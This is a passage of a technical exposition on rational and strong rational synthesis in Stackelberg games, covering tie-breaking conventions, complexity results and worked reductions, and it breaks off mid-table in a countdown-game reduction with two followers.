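Even after rationality is defined, a leader strategy can have several rational responses with different costs for the leader. In cooperative synthesis, the leader can assume that the environment will choose the response with the lowest cost, whereas in non-cooperative synthesis the leader must plan for the one with the highest.

If every leader strategy has at least one rational response, the lowest bound the leader can meet cooperatively is at most the lowest it can meet non-cooperatively, which is at most its hostile value. So if the leader cannot meet a bound cooperatively, it cannot meet that bound non-cooperatively or against a hostile environment either.

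### Suggesting an equilibrium to the followers

In the original formulation by Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, the algorithm produces a strategy for every player. The system follows its own strategy and suggests the others to the agents around it. The suggested strategies form an equilibrium, so no agent gains by deviating alone. Many protocols work roughly like this. The designer publishes client software along with the server, and most users run the client unmodified if they gain nothing by changing it.

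Kupferman and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2014, find this too optimistic for many settings. A rational agent may prefer another strategy that is just as good for it, and sometimes the system cannot communicate a suggestion. They therefore look for a strategy for the system alone that satisfies its specification in every equilibrium. This is the non-cooperative problem, which they call strong rational synthesis.

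Their example is a file-sharing network in which a server decides when each of two clients may download. The server's specification says that a client may download only if the other client uploaded in the previous step, and that both clients must upload infinitely often. Each client only wants to download infinitely often. Hostile clients could defeat the server by never uploading. With rational clients, the server can allow every download that its rule permits and suggest tit for tat, in which each client uploads in the first step and then whenever the other client does. Both clients then keep downloading, so neither has a reason to change strategy.

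Under the same server strategy, two clients that never upload are also in equilibrium. A client that started uploading alone would help the other one but would still have nothing to download. Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the non-cooperative problem has no solution here, but their argument rules out only this one server strategy. Because the clients choose simultaneously and do not randomise, a server that threatens to break its own rule can succeed:

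- As long as the clients always make the same choice, the server allows downloads after each step in which both upload.
- The first time only one client uploads, the server waits for the next step. It then lets one client download for ever and the other never again. Client 1 wins if the two choices in that step are the same, and client 2 wins if they differ.

If only one client uploads in a step, whichever client loses could have won by making the other choice in the next step, so the play is not an equilibrium. A play in which both clients stop uploading is not an equilibrium either, because one of them could upload alone and then make the winning choice. Therefore, in every equilibrium both clients keep uploading and the server never breaks its rule.

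The clients in this example have a reason to accept the suggestion, since tit for tat gives them both what they want. The main risk is that they never hear of it. A suggestion is less reliable when a follower gains nothing by accepting it.

### A tie that decides the answer

Bruyère and colleagues use a small game with one follower to show that cooperative synthesis is hard. With the weights 1, 2 and 3, the follower can take either an exit L, which costs it 3 and leaves the leader with an infinite cost, or a path to R, which is a target for both players. Along this path, the leader adds each weight either to its own cost or to the follower's, so the two costs at R always add up to 6.

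| Weights the leader takes | Leader's cost at R | Follower's cost at R | Follower's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6 | L |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | L |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | L |
| 3, or 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | L or R |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 | R |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | R |
| all | 6 | 0 | R |

With a bound of 3, the leader must leave the follower a cost of at least 3. If it leaves more, the follower exits. If it leaves exactly 3, both choices are rational, and the leader meets its bound only if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The answer is therefore yes for cooperative synthesis and no for non-cooperative synthesis. With a bound of 4, the leader can take the weights 1 and 3 and leave the follower a cost of 2. The follower then strictly prefers R, so the leader meets its bound without relying on a tie-break.

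For any list of positive integers with total T, set both the follower's exit cost and the bound to T/2. The leader then has a favourable response exactly when it can split the list into two parts with equal sums. Cooperative synthesis is therefore NP-hard even with one follower.

In Stackelberg games, the optimistic convention is that a follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the pessimistic convention is the opposite. A common argument for optimism is that the leader can turn a tie into a strict preference by giving the follower slightly more. In the example above, this raises the leader's cost from 3 to 4, but the increase can be much larger when costs come in large units. If the list consists of two weights of 1,000 and the exit costs the follower 1,000, an optimistic leader expects a cost of 1,000, while a leader that needs a strict preference has to take both weights and incurs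 2,000.

### Indifference without limit

Sometimes the leader has no incentive to offer the follower. In the looping game where every edge costs the follower 0, the follower can loop k times before leaving, which costs the leader k + 1.

An optimistic leader can expect a cost of 1. The answer to the non-cooperative synthesis problem is no for every bound, even though the leader reaches its target in every rational response.

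The pessimistic convention does not require a malicious follower. A program might loop because of an old timer, or while waiting for an event that the model leaves out. The delay adds nothing to the program's cost, so the designer cannot predict from its weights when it will leave the loop.

The difficulty remains under a more demanding notion of rationality, in which each player follows a dominant strategy, one that is best for that player whatever the others do. In another example from Kupferman and colleagues, the system needs an agent to perform an action p at some point, while the agent's own goal is to perform p or q. "Eventually do p" and "eventually do q and never do p" are both dominant strategies for the agent, but the system fails if the agent picks the second.

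### How hard it is to find one good response

Kupferman and colleagues state goals in linear temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "every request is eventually granted". For these goals, the cooperative and non-cooperative problems are both 2EXPTIME-complete. Problems in 2EXPTIME can be solved in at most 2^(2^p(n)) steps, where n is the input size and p is a polynomial. Synthesis against a hostile environment, a special case of both problems, is also 2EXPTIME-complete for this logic. The logic already makes synthesis so hard that whether the leader expects the best or the worst response does not change the complexity class.

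For simpler goals, the non-cooperative problem is usually harder than the cooperative one. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, which keeps the cooperative convention, describes the non-cooperative problem as computationally harder. Bruyère and colleagues prove that, with reachability costs, cooperative synthesis is NP-complete for Nash responses and PSPACE-complete for Pareto-optimal ones. The non-cooperative versions are EXPTIME-hard with two or more Nash followers and NEXPTIME-hard for a Pareto-optimal environment.

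The cooperative algorithms for both definitions start by guessing a play that meets the leader's bound. This play can be short, unlike a counterexample in verification, because the leader's cost has to be small and removing cycles never raises a cost. A lasso with at most (t + 3)n vertices is therefore enough, where t is the number of followers or environment goals and n is the number of vertices in the arena.

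For Nash responses, the algorithm then only has to compare remaining costs with coalition values. One number per vertex is enough, because only one follower deviates at a time and cares about a single cost.

Against a Pareto-optimal environment, the leader must be able to respond to every deviation so that the resulting play does not dominate the guessed play. The goal the leader can spoil may depend on the environment's later moves, so a single number per vertex cannot describe the situation.

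The proof of PSPACE-hardness turns this into a game about a logical formula. The environment can stop at once, which takes the leader to its target and achieves one environment goal for each clause of the formula. If it continues, it achieves one extra goal, but the leader misses its target. The leader and the environment then take turns setting the formula's variables, and the environment achieves only the goals of the clauses that are true. Stopping is Pareto-optimal exactly when the leader can always make at least one clause false.

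For example, the clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" are both true when x and y differ. If the environment sets x and the leader then sets y, the leader can make one clause false by copying the environment's choice. Stopping is then rational, and the cooperative answer is yes. If the leader has to set x first, the environment gives y the opposite value and achieves every goal, so stopping is not rational.

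### Stackelberg values for long-run payoffs

The same question arises when players collect payoffs forever instead of trying to reach a target. *The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games* (Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin, 2020) studies a leader and one follower who each want a high payoff. The cooperative Stackelberg value is the most the leader can get if the follower picks the best response that is most favorable to the leader, and the adversarial value is the most the leader can get if the follower picks the least favorable one.

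Filiot and colleagues first consider mean payoff, the long-run average of the weights along a play. With this payoff, the follower may have no best response. In one of their games, the leader announces a strategy under which the follower's average depends on how many times it waits before moving on. Waiting once more always improves the average, so no response is best. This can happen only if the leader's strategy can count without limit. If the strategy uses finite memory, the follower always has a best response. When no best response exists, they use responses whose payoff is within some small ε of the best possible.

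The leader may also have no strategy that achieves the adversarial value. In another game, the follower can leave for a payoff of 1, which gives the leader 0. The leader can keep it from leaving by sharing payoffs in a cycle, but anything extra for the follower comes out of the leader's share. If the follower gets exactly 1 in the cycle, the leader also gets 1, but the follower might then leave. If the follower gets 1 + ε, it stays and the leader gets 1 − ε. The leader can therefore guarantee a payoff arbitrarily close to 1, but not 1 itself. The argument for the optimistic convention works well here, because the leader can make the inducement arbitrarily small.

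To decide whether the adversarial value exceeds a threshold c, Filiot and colleagues look for a play that gives the leader more than c and the follower some payoff d. The play must avoid every vertex from which the follower could secure at least d while holding the leader to at most c. The leader announces this play and, if the follower deviates, ensures that either the follower gets less than d or the leader still gets more than c. The second possibility covers ties. In the cooperative problem, the leader's punishment only has to limit the follower's payoff, but here the leader has to control both payoffs at once.

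Such a play has a short description consisting of a path to two cycles, the proportions in which it mixes them, and a memoryless punishing strategy for each vertex it visits. Deciding whether the adversarial value is greater than c is therefore in NP, and an algorithm can also compute the value.

The discounted sum multiplies the weight at step k by λᵏ, for a fixed λ between 0 and 1, so early payoffs count most. Best responses now always exist, but exact thresholds become very difficult to decide. In one game, the follower can leave or let the leader choose an infinite sequence in which each term is one of two given numbers. The leader receives the discounted sum of the sequence, and the follower loses the same amount. The leader wants at least x, but the follower stays only if it loses at most x. The leader therefore needs a sum of exactly x, and it also needs the follower to stay when leaving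 would be equally good.

The target discounted-sum problem is to decide whether some sequence of two given numbers has a given discounted sum. Nobody had a general algorithm for it when Filiot and colleagues wrote, so they relaxed the problem of comparing the leader's value with a threshold. In the relaxed version, an algorithm has to answer correctly only if the value is more than ε away from the threshold. Weights far in the future then hardly matter, so the leader needs only a computable amount of memory. This version is therefore decidable for both the cooperative and the adversarial value, although it is still NP-hard.

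### Followers that are only nearly optimal

A pessimistic leader prepares for ties, but it still assumes that the follower never accepts even a slightly worse result and that the designer has the weights exactly right. *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (Balachander, Guha and Raskin, 2020) shows that small errors in either assumption can break the guarantee.

In one example, the leader chooses between two moves, left and right. The follower's best response gives the leader 10 after left and 8 after right, so left looks better. But if the designer's weights are off by up to 0.6, the follower's two options after left may actually give the follower 9.45 and 9.55, reversing their order in the model. The follower then picks the other option, and the leader gets 0 instead of 10.

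If the analysis assumes a hostile environment and every weight is off by less than δ, the average payoff that a strategy guarantees falls by less than δ. With a rational follower, even a tiny error can change which response is best, and Balachander and colleagues construct games in which the resulting loss is arbitrarily large.

Their remedy is to make the leader prepare for every ε-best response, meaning every response that gives the follower a payoff less than ε below its maximum. This also protects against errors in the weights. Suppose each weight in the real game differs from the model by less than δ. The follower's best response in the real game may have a payoff up to δ lower in the model, and the best payoff in the model may be up to δ higher than in the real game. The follower's choice in the real game is therefore a 2δ-best response in the model. A strategy that guarantees c against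 all 2δ-best responses in the model guarantees more than c − δ in the real game.

For δ = 0.6, the leader has to consider responses that give the follower up to 1.2 less than its maximum. These include the bad response on the left, so going left guarantees only 0. Going right guarantees 8 in the model and more than 7.4 in any game with errors below 0.6.

The converse does not hold, because a strategy can withstand every small error in the weights and still do badly against a nearly optimal follower. Such a follower can spend most of its time on its best cycle and a small fraction elsewhere, which lowers its own payoff only slightly. If the leader's payoff on that cycle is very large, the time spent elsewhere can greatly reduce the leader's payoff.

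The threshold problem stays in NP when the leader prepares for ε-best responses. Unattainable values are no longer a problem, because some leader strategy always achieves the best guarantee, though it may need infinite memory. Balachander and colleagues can also compute the largest ε for which the leader's guarantee stays above a given threshold, so a designer can judge whether the actual follower is likely to fall that far short of a best response.

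Their results concern mean payoff, but a similar margin also makes sense for reachability costs. In the game with weights 1, 2 and 3, suppose the follower may accept a cost up to 1 above its minimum. If the leader takes a cost of 4 and leaves the follower 2, the exit at 3 becomes acceptable and the guarantee fails, so the leader has to take 5 and leave the follower 1. If the follower may accept up to 2 above its minimum, the leader has to take all 6. If it may accept up to 3 above, no leader strategy rules out the exit.

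## Deciding whether a leader strategy exists: one follower

In general, the leader has infinitely many strategies, because it may move differently after every history. With a single follower, an algorithm can still decide whether any of them meets the bound against every rational response. Bruyère and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. They also show that if the leader has a suitable strategy, it has one that a Mealy machine with polynomially many states can carry out.

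### From a strategy to a single path

Let d be the follower's lowest cost on any play consistent with a leader strategy σ₀. The rational responses are exactly the consistent plays that cost the follower d, so σ₀ is suitable if the leader's cost is at most c on each of them.

Suppose first that d is infinite. The follower then cannot reach its target, so it is indifferent between all consistent plays, and the leader has to meet its bound on every one. The leader can do this only if its value against a hostile follower, val(v₀), is at most c. The algorithm computes this value first and answers yes if it is at most c.

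If this test fails, any suitable strategy must have a finite d. Some best response then reaches the follower's target, and because the strategy is suitable, it also reaches the leader's target. The algorithm guesses such a play up to the point where it has visited both targets. This path must cost the leader at most c, and its cost to the follower is the candidate for d.

The leader announces that it will follow this path for as long as the follower does. We still need to check whether the leader can respond suitably at every point where the follower could leave the path.

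### What happens if the follower leaves the path

Suppose the follower leaves the path for a vertex u before reaching its target. Let k₀ and k₁ be the weights the leader and the follower have accumulated by then, including the edge to u. From u, the follower can secure its coalition value Val₁(u). The algorithm compares k₁ + Val₁(u) with d.

- If the sum is lower than d, the follower gains by leaving, whatever the leader has announced. The guessed path cannot be a best response, so the algorithm rejects it.
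- If the sum is higher than d, the leader can announce that it will hold the follower to this higher cost. Leaving is then irrational, and the leader has nothing else to check.
- If the sum equals d, the leader can stop the follower from doing better by leaving, but not from doing equally well. The leader must also keep its own cost within c on every continuation that costs the follower exactly d.

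If the follower has already reached its target when it leaves, its cost is d on every continuation, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. The leader must therefore either have reached its own target already or be able to reach it from u within the rest of its bound, even against a hostile follower. This means that k₀ + val(u) must be at most c.

A tie occurs in the following small arena, invented for illustration. The follower owns s, q and r, and the leader owns p. Play begins at s and ends at x or y, which are targets for both players.

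| Edge | Leader's weight | Follower's weight |
|---|---|---|
| s → x | 4 | 6 |
| s → p | 1 | 1 |
| p → q | 2 | 1 |
| p → r | 1 | 3 |
| q → x | 3 | 4 |
| q → y | 9 | 4 |
| r → x | 4 | 2 |
| r → y | 12 | 5 |

Let the bound be 10. A hostile follower would go to p. The leader's best move from there is to q, and the follower would then go to y. This costs the leader 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, so the first test fails.

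The algorithm might now guess the path from s straight to x, which costs the leader 4 and the follower 6. The follower can leave this path only by moving to p, at a cost of 1. From p, it can secure a further cost of 5, whether the leader moves to q (1 + 4) or to r (3 + 2). Leaving the path therefore costs the follower 6 in total, the same as staying on it.

If the leader announces the move to q, the follower has three plays that cost it 6, and the one that ends at y costs the leader 12. If the leader announces the move to r, only the plays that end at x cost the follower 6, and they cost the leader 4 or 6. Continuing from r to y would cost the leader 14, but a rational follower won't do it because it would cost the follower 9. The move to r therefore meets the bound, although the move to q is better against a hostile follower.

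Changing the follower's weight on the edge from s to p produces the other two cases. With a weight of 2, leaving costs the follower at least 7, so the leader may announce either move. With a weight of 0, leaving costs the follower only 5, so the algorithm rejects the direct path to x. The leader still has a suitable strategy, because the path through p and r to x now costs the leader 6 and the follower 5, and it passes every check.

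### Resolving a tie

In a larger arena, many moves by both players may follow a tied departure. Call an edge from v to v′ tight if

Val₁(v) = w₁(v, v′) + Val₁(v′).

A tight edge preserves the follower's optimum, so a player who takes one leaves the total that the follower can secure at exactly d. Edges that are not tight have different effects depending on who takes them:

- If the follower takes one, it gives up part of what it could have secured. The leader can then hold its total above d, so the play is no longer a rational response.
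- If the leader takes one, the follower can finish with a total below d. The guessed path would then no longer be a best response, so the leader must not take such an edge.

The leader therefore only has to consider play along tight edges. As long as both players stay on them, the follower can still finish at d, and it doesn't care what this costs the leader. The leader has to assume that the follower will make the leader's cost as high as possible, so this part of the problem is a zero-sum game over that cost. In the example, every edge except r → y is tight.

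The game ends when the token reaches either player's target. If the leader arrives first, its cost is fixed, and from then on it only has to prevent the follower from finishing with a cost below d. If the follower arrives first, the follower's cost is d, and the leader still has to reach its own target against a follower that no longer has a reason to help. The leader's total then includes its value at that vertex against a hostile follower. The leader passes the check if it can keep this total plus k₀ at or below c.

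The token may also go round a cycle of tight edges, which adds nothing to the follower's cost but may add to the leader's. The follower could circle until it breaks the leader's bound and still finish at d, as in the game where looping at v₀ is free. The leader therefore fails the check if it cannot keep the token off such a cycle.

Because the weights are nonnegative, the leader again has a memoryless optimal strategy. The algorithm guesses this strategy and checks it in polynomial time. It first looks for a reachable cycle that adds to the leader's cost. If there is none, it finds the highest-cost path that the follower can still choose.

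### Threats that would hurt the leader

When leaving costs the follower more than d, the leader may have to threaten a move that would be terrible for itself. Add a vertex z to the example, whose only outgoing edge is a loop, and let the leader move there from p. Neither player has a target at z, so both would have infinite cost there. If the leader announces this move, the follower avoids p and goes straight from s to x, and the leader's cost is 4.

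Without z, the lowest bound the leader can meet is 6, because the follower may choose the tied play through r. To meet a bound of 4 or 5, the leader has to threaten to go to z, where it would never reach its target. A method that chose the leader's lowest-cost continuation after every history would miss this strategy. The threat adds nothing to the leader's cost as long as the follower responds rationally, but if the follower goes to p by mistake, the leader's cost is infinite.

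### Why a short path is enough

The path is a usable certificate only if it is short. Suppose a best response to a suitable strategy visits a vertex v twice, and neither player reaches its target for the first time between the two visits. The leader can remove the cycle by acting after the first visit to v as it originally did after the second.

Removing the cycle lowers each player's cost on every play that continues from v by the cycle's weight for that player, or leaves it unchanged if the player had already reached its target. The follower's cost falls by the same amount on all these plays, so the shortened path is still its best option among them. Plays that leave the path before v still cost the follower at least d. If removing the cycle lowered the follower's cost, these plays are now worse for it than the shortened path. Otherwise, any that tie with the shortened path also tied with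 the original, and the leader already met its bound on them. The strategy therefore remains suitable.

For a Pareto-optimal environment with separate weights, the same step could make a bad play rational again. When there is only one cost to compare, the shortened best response is always at least as good for the follower as any bad play whose cost the step also lowers.

Repeating this step leaves a path that visits no vertex twice before the first player arrives, and none twice between the two arrivals, so a path with at most 2n edges is enough, where n is the number of vertices. The follower can leave such a path in only polynomially many ways, so the algorithm can check them all in nondeterministic polynomial time.

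If all the checks succeed, the leader can combine its responses into one strategy, under which the follower's minimum is exactly d and every tied play meets the bound. Conversely, if a suitable strategy exists, the follower's shortened best response to it passes all the checks, because the strategy provides a response to every departure.

### Subset sum as a choice of costs

Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from subset sum. Suppose the entries are 2 and 3 and the target sum is 3. The follower first chooses between an exit, which is a target only for the follower, and a corridor that ends at a target for both players. The exit costs the follower 9. The corridor has a base cost of 5 for each player, and the leader chooses which entries to select along it. Each selected entry is added to the follower's cost, and the rest are added to the leader's. The leader's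 cost bound is 7.

| Entries selected | Leader's cost in the corridor | Follower's cost in the corridor | Follower's best choice | Does the leader meet the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 5 | corridor | no |
| only 2 | 8 | 7 | corridor | no |
| only 3 | 7 | 8 | corridor | yes |
| both | 5 | 10 | exit | no |

If the leader selects neither entry, or only 2, the follower enters the corridor, but the leader's cost there is too high. If the leader selects both, its cost in the corridor would be only 5, but the follower takes the exit and the leader never arrives. Selecting only 3 shifts enough of the cost to the follower to meet the leader's bound, and the follower still enters the corridor.

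For m entries with total A and target sum T, the basic cost is 2m + 1, the bound is 2m + 1 + A − T, and the exit costs the follower 2m + 2 + T. The leader must select entries that add up to at least T to meet its bound. If they add up to T + 1 or more, the exit is at least as good for the follower as the corridor. A suitable strategy therefore exists exactly when some of the entries add up to T.

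The exit must cost exactly 9. If it cost 8, the follower would be indifferent when the leader selects only 3, and it might leave. Unlike in the reduction for cooperative synthesis, the follower strictly prefers the corridor in the successful case. Every edge also has a positive weight for both players, so the hardness does not come from followers that can delay at no cost.

Once the algorithm has guessed a path through the corridor, it has only one departure to check, the exit at the start. The only difficulty is choosing which entries to select, and this is hard only when the numbers are large. If the weights and the bound are small, an algorithm can avoid guessing by building a larger arena whose vertices also record both players' accumulated costs, up to c and d, and which players have arrived. This arena has at most 4n(c + 2)(d + 2) vertices. For each possible d up to 2nW, where W is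 the largest weight, the algorithm finds the vertices from which the leader can ensure that either its own cost is at most c or the follower's is more than d. It then searches among them for a path with suitable costs. The running time is polynomial in n, c and W, and is exponential in the input length only because the numbers are written in binary.

### The error in the conference version

In the version published at the CONCUR conference in 2024, Bruyère and colleagues instead placed the one-follower problem in EXPTIME and claimed that it was PSPACE-hard. If that claim were true, the NP algorithm would imply that NP equals PSPACE, which few researchers expect. In the corrected version, Bruyère and colleagues explain that the hardness proof relied on a faulty reduction.

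The reduction starts from a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers. One player wants the total to be exactly T, whatever the other chooses, and deciding whether this player can succeed is PSPACE-complete. In the graph version, the leader plays this role and the follower plays the opponent. The follower may first leave at a cost of T + 1, in which case the leader never reaches its target. If the follower stays, every chosen number s adds s to the follower's cost and T − s to the leader's.

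The leader only has to deal with the follower's best responses, but the proof assumed that a suitable leader strategy must reach the total T against every sequence of choices by the follower. A sequence that leads to a wrong total may not be a best response, because the follower could have done better by choosing differently earlier.

A case with T = 3 and one choice each shows the problem. The follower chooses 1 or 3, and then the leader chooses 2 or 3. In the number game, the leader's side loses, because if the follower chooses 3, the total is at least 5. In the graph game, the bound for this case is 3, and the leader can announce that it will always choose 2.

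| Follower's choice | Follower's cost | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|
| leave at once | 4 | ∞ |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

The follower chooses 1, and the leader meets its bound. The graph game therefore has a suitable strategy even though the leader's side loses the number game, so the reduction gives the wrong answer.

The number game requires an opponent that might make any choice, which a cost-minimising follower would not do. A follower that accepts any cost below a fixed limit is closer to such an opponent, since it may have many acceptable plays with different costs. For this kind of follower, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

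### How much the leader has to remember

The leader never needs memory against a hostile environment but may need it against one rational follower, as another small arena shows. The follower starts at s, where it can take an exit at a cost of 3 or move to a hub that the leader owns. From the hub, the leader can move to f, the follower's target, or to ℓ, the leader's target. The only edge from f leads back to the hub. The exit is a target for the follower but not for the leader, and neither the exit nor ℓ leads anywhere else. Every other edge has a cost of 1 for each player.

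If the leader always moves from the hub to ℓ, the follower can't reach f, so it takes the exit. If the leader always moves to f, the follower comes to the hub, but the token goes back and forth between the hub and f forever and the leader never reaches ℓ. The leader therefore has to move to f the first time and to ℓ the second time. The follower's cost is then 2, so it prefers the hub to the exit, and the leader's cost is 4. The path visits the hub twice, but the leader can't cut out this cycle because it contains the follower's first visit to its target.

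In general, the machine needs at most 2n + 1 states to track how far the token has come along the guessed path. After a departure from the path, it uses one of three kinds of memoryless behaviour: maximising the follower's cost, minimising the leader's cost or playing the game on tight edges. In the last case, it must also detect when the follower takes an edge that is not tight, or when a player arrives, and then switch to one of the other two. Polynomially many states are enough for all of this.

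Filiot and colleagues introduced the idea of guessing one play and checking every departure from it, which they used for long-run average payoffs. Because costs are whole numbers, if the leader can guarantee some finite bound, there is a lowest bound it can guarantee, whereas the best average payoff is not always attainable. A designer can find this lowest bound by binary search, running the decision procedure at each step.

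The method depends on the follower having a single cost to minimise. In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) describe preferences by an automaton that reads two plays side by side and accepts if the player prefers the second. Such preferences can express reachability costs, but they can also be cyclic, so that for every play there is another the follower prefers. In that case there is no minimum d to compare a departure with. Bruyère and colleagues prove that for these preferences in general, non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable even with one follower, although checking a given machine is PSPACE-complete.

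## Deciding whether a leader strategy exists: several followers

The one-follower algorithm guesses one best response and compares every deviation from it with a single number, the follower's lowest cost. With several followers, there may be many Nash outcomes, and the leader must meet its bound on all of them. Whether a play is a Nash outcome also depends on what each follower could secure by deviating, and therefore on the leader's moves in parts of the game that the play never reaches. Condurache and colleagues found a way to handle this when players care only about reaching their targets. When costs also matter, nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve the problem.

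### Strategies as trees

The histories that can occur under a leader strategy form a tree. Its root is the initial vertex, and the children of a history extend it by one move. A history that ends at a leader vertex has one child, given by the move that the strategy prescribes, and a history that ends at a follower's vertex has one child for each outgoing edge. The infinite branches of the tree are the plays consistent with the strategy.

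Suppose that all weights are 0 and that the leader misses its target on some branch. The strategy can still be suitable, provided that this branch is not a Nash outcome. Condurache and colleagues show that a strategy is suitable exactly when every branch satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- the leader reaches its target;
- some follower misses its own target, although at some point on the branch it could have forced a visit to that target, whatever the other followers did.

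Such a point is called a good deviation. The other followers count as opponents, but the leader does not, because it keeps to its announced strategy. If no follower that misses its target has a good deviation, the other followers can punish any such follower for leaving the branch, so the branch is a Nash outcome.

The example with vertices v₀ to v₅ shows both cases if every weight is 0. The leader wants to reach v₃ or v₄, follower 1 wants v₃ or v₅, and follower 2 wants v₁ or v₄.

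If the leader announces the move from v₁ to v₃, the tree has three branches. The leader reaches its target on the branches that end at v₃ and v₄. On the third, v₀ → v₂ → v₅, both the leader and follower 2 miss their targets, but follower 2 could have done better by moving to v₄. The strategy is therefore suitable. If the leader instead announces the move to v₂, the tree contains the branch v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₅. Both followers reach their targets on this branch, so neither has a reason to deviate. The strategy fails because the leader does not reach its target there.

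### Checking all branches with an automaton

A tree has infinitely many branches, so an algorithm cannot check them one by one. Condurache and colleagues use a tree automaton, a finite-state machine that starts in one state at the root and, at each node, assigns a state to each child. The automaton is nondeterministic, so it may have several options at a node. It accepts a tree if some choice of options makes every branch meet an acceptance condition.

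Each state records the current vertex and two separate sets of followers, W and D. A follower is in W if the automaton has claimed that this follower can force a visit to its target from here and still has to verify the claim. A follower is in D if it passed a good deviation earlier on the branch. All followers start outside both sets, and the sets change only at the followers' vertices:

1. At a vertex of follower i, the automaton may claim a good deviation. It then picks the child that i should have chosen, adds i to W there, and adds i to D at all the other children.
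2. If i is already in W when the branch reaches one of its vertices, the automaton picks the child where i keeps its promised win. At the other children it moves i from W to D, because i has just given up a win.
3. At the vertices of other players, i stays in W at every child, since the claim has to hold whatever they do.

On an acceptable branch, every follower that stays in W forever reaches its target, and either the leader reaches its target or some follower in D misses its target.

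When the leader moves from v₁ to v₃ in the example, the automaton can claim at v₂ that follower 2 should move to v₄. On the branch to v₄, follower 2 is in W and reaches its target, which confirms the claim. On the branch to v₅, follower 2 is in D and never reaches its target, so the leader's failure there does not count against the strategy.

The automaton accepts exactly the suitable leader strategies, so a designer could choose among them by some other criterion. To find out whether any exist, Condurache and colleagues turn the question into a zero-sum game. A builder proposes the leader's moves and the automaton's claims, and a critic picks one child at each node to look for a branch that fails.

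With n vertices and t followers, the automaton may have about 3ᵗn states, since each follower is in W, in D or in neither. A follower can enter W or D and can move from W to D, but it never goes back, so the two sets change at most 2t times along a branch, and each branch visits far fewer states. A state must therefore repeat within polynomially many moves, and the resulting cycle determines who wins. An algorithm can explore the branches one at a time up to that point, keeping only the current one in memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

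### Making a follower regret going on

Condurache and colleagues also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard. They start from a logical formula in which each variable is quantified by "there is" or "for every". The leader sets the "there is" variables, and one follower, the opponent, sets the others. Each variable also has two further followers, one for the value true and one for false.

When a variable receives a value, the token passes a vertex that belongs to the follower for that value. This follower can end the game with a win for everybody or let it continue. If no follower ends the game, the opponent finally picks a clause of the formula and the leader picks a literal from that clause. Everybody then wins except the leader and the follower for the chosen literal.

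Suppose the leader picks the literal "x₁ is true". If x₁ was set to true, the losing follower had an opportunity to end the game and win, so the play is not a Nash outcome. If x₁ was set to false, the losing follower never owned a vertex on the play and could not have changed the outcome, so the leader loses in a rational response. The leader can avoid this only if it can always pick a true literal, which means that the formula is true.

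The leader loses every play that reaches a clause. Its strategy works by ensuring that, in any such play, some follower could have done better by stopping it from getting there.

The reduction uses 2m + 1 followers for m variables, and the hardness result depends on this growth. If the number of followers is fixed in advance, for example at two, the factor 3ᵗ is a constant, and Condurache and colleagues show that the problem without costs can then be solved in polynomial time.

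### Why costs break the method

With costs, the condition on a branch becomes that either the leader's cost is at most c, or some follower could, at some point on the branch, have secured a lower total cost than it incurs by staying. The leader's cost is easy to track because a counter can stop at c + 1, but the followers' costs are difficult to track.

In the yes-or-no setting, the automaton only has to check that follower i can still reach its target. With costs, it has to choose a number k and check two conditions in different parts of the tree. Follower i's total cost must be at most k after the deviation and greater than k on the branch that i should have left.

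Bruyère and colleagues point out that these costs have no fixed limit and vary with the leader strategy that the algorithm is looking for. In a small arena invented to illustrate this, a follower chooses between two leader vertices, p and q. The leader may wait at either vertex any number of times, and every wait costs the follower 1 and the leader nothing. The token then goes from p to a target of the follower alone, or from q to a target of both players.

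If the leader waits j times at p and k times at q, the follower is certain to choose q exactly when k is less than j. The numbers j and k belong to separate subtrees, and both can be arbitrarily large. A machine with finitely many states cannot compare them, so no ordinary tree automaton accepts exactly the suitable strategies. Some richer automata can enforce constraints between subtrees, but whether such an automaton accepts any tree is undecidable in general. The problem is known to be decidable only for certain restricted kinds.

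Synthesis itself may still be decidable. Comparisons between plays make it undecidable for the automaton-defined preferences that Bruyère and colleagues study, but costs have more structure. In the small arena, the leader can simply wait once at p and not at all at q. An algorithm would exist if someone could compute a ceiling from the input such that, whenever a suitable strategy exists, at least one keeps every k that the automaton has to guess below the ceiling. The automaton could then store all the relevant numbers in its states.

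Removing cycles from the best response provides such a ceiling when there is one follower, but with several there may be no single best response to start from. Suppose follower A starts at its target and chooses between left and right. Follower B then chooses between two endings, one good and one bad for the leader.

| Side | B's cost at the good ending | B's cost at the bad ending |
|---|---|---|
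| Left | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 3 | 4 |

A is indifferent, so it may go either way, and B then picks the ending that costs it less. The Nash outcomes cost B 1 and 3, but a play that costs B 2 is irrational, so no single cost threshold separates B's rational plays from the rest. In a larger arena, A's moves can lead to many situations, each with its own threshold. Shortening the plays in one part of the tree may lower B's cost at a bad ending so much that B no longer has a reason to avoid it.

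### A countdown with two followers

The problem is already EXPTIME-hard with two followers. Bruyère and colleagues prove this using countdown games, in which a player tries to make a running total hit a given number exactly and loses if the total exceeds it. At each vertex, the player adds one of the available durations to the total, and the opponent then picks the next vertex from those that duration allows. Deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete, because a running total written with few binary digits can still take exponentially many values.

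In the graph version, the leader picks the durations and follower 1 is the opponent. Follower 2 makes only one real decision, which is whether to enter the countdown or stay out. Take a countdown with a single vertex, the durations 2 and 3, and the total 5. The costs are then as follows:

- Staying out costs the leader and follower 2 twice the total, which is 10 each. The leader's bound is also 10.
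- Each completed round costs both of them twice the chosen duration.
- In any round, after the leader has picked a duration, follower 1 can end the game through an exit. The leader still incurs twice the duration, but follower 2 incurs only 1.
- Follower 1's cost is 0 whatever happens.

The table compares a leader that picks 2 and then 3 with one that picks 3 twice. Both pick 2 in the third round.

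| How the play ends | Leader (2, then 3) | Follower 2 (2, then 3) | Leader (3, then 3) | Follower 2 (3, then 3) |
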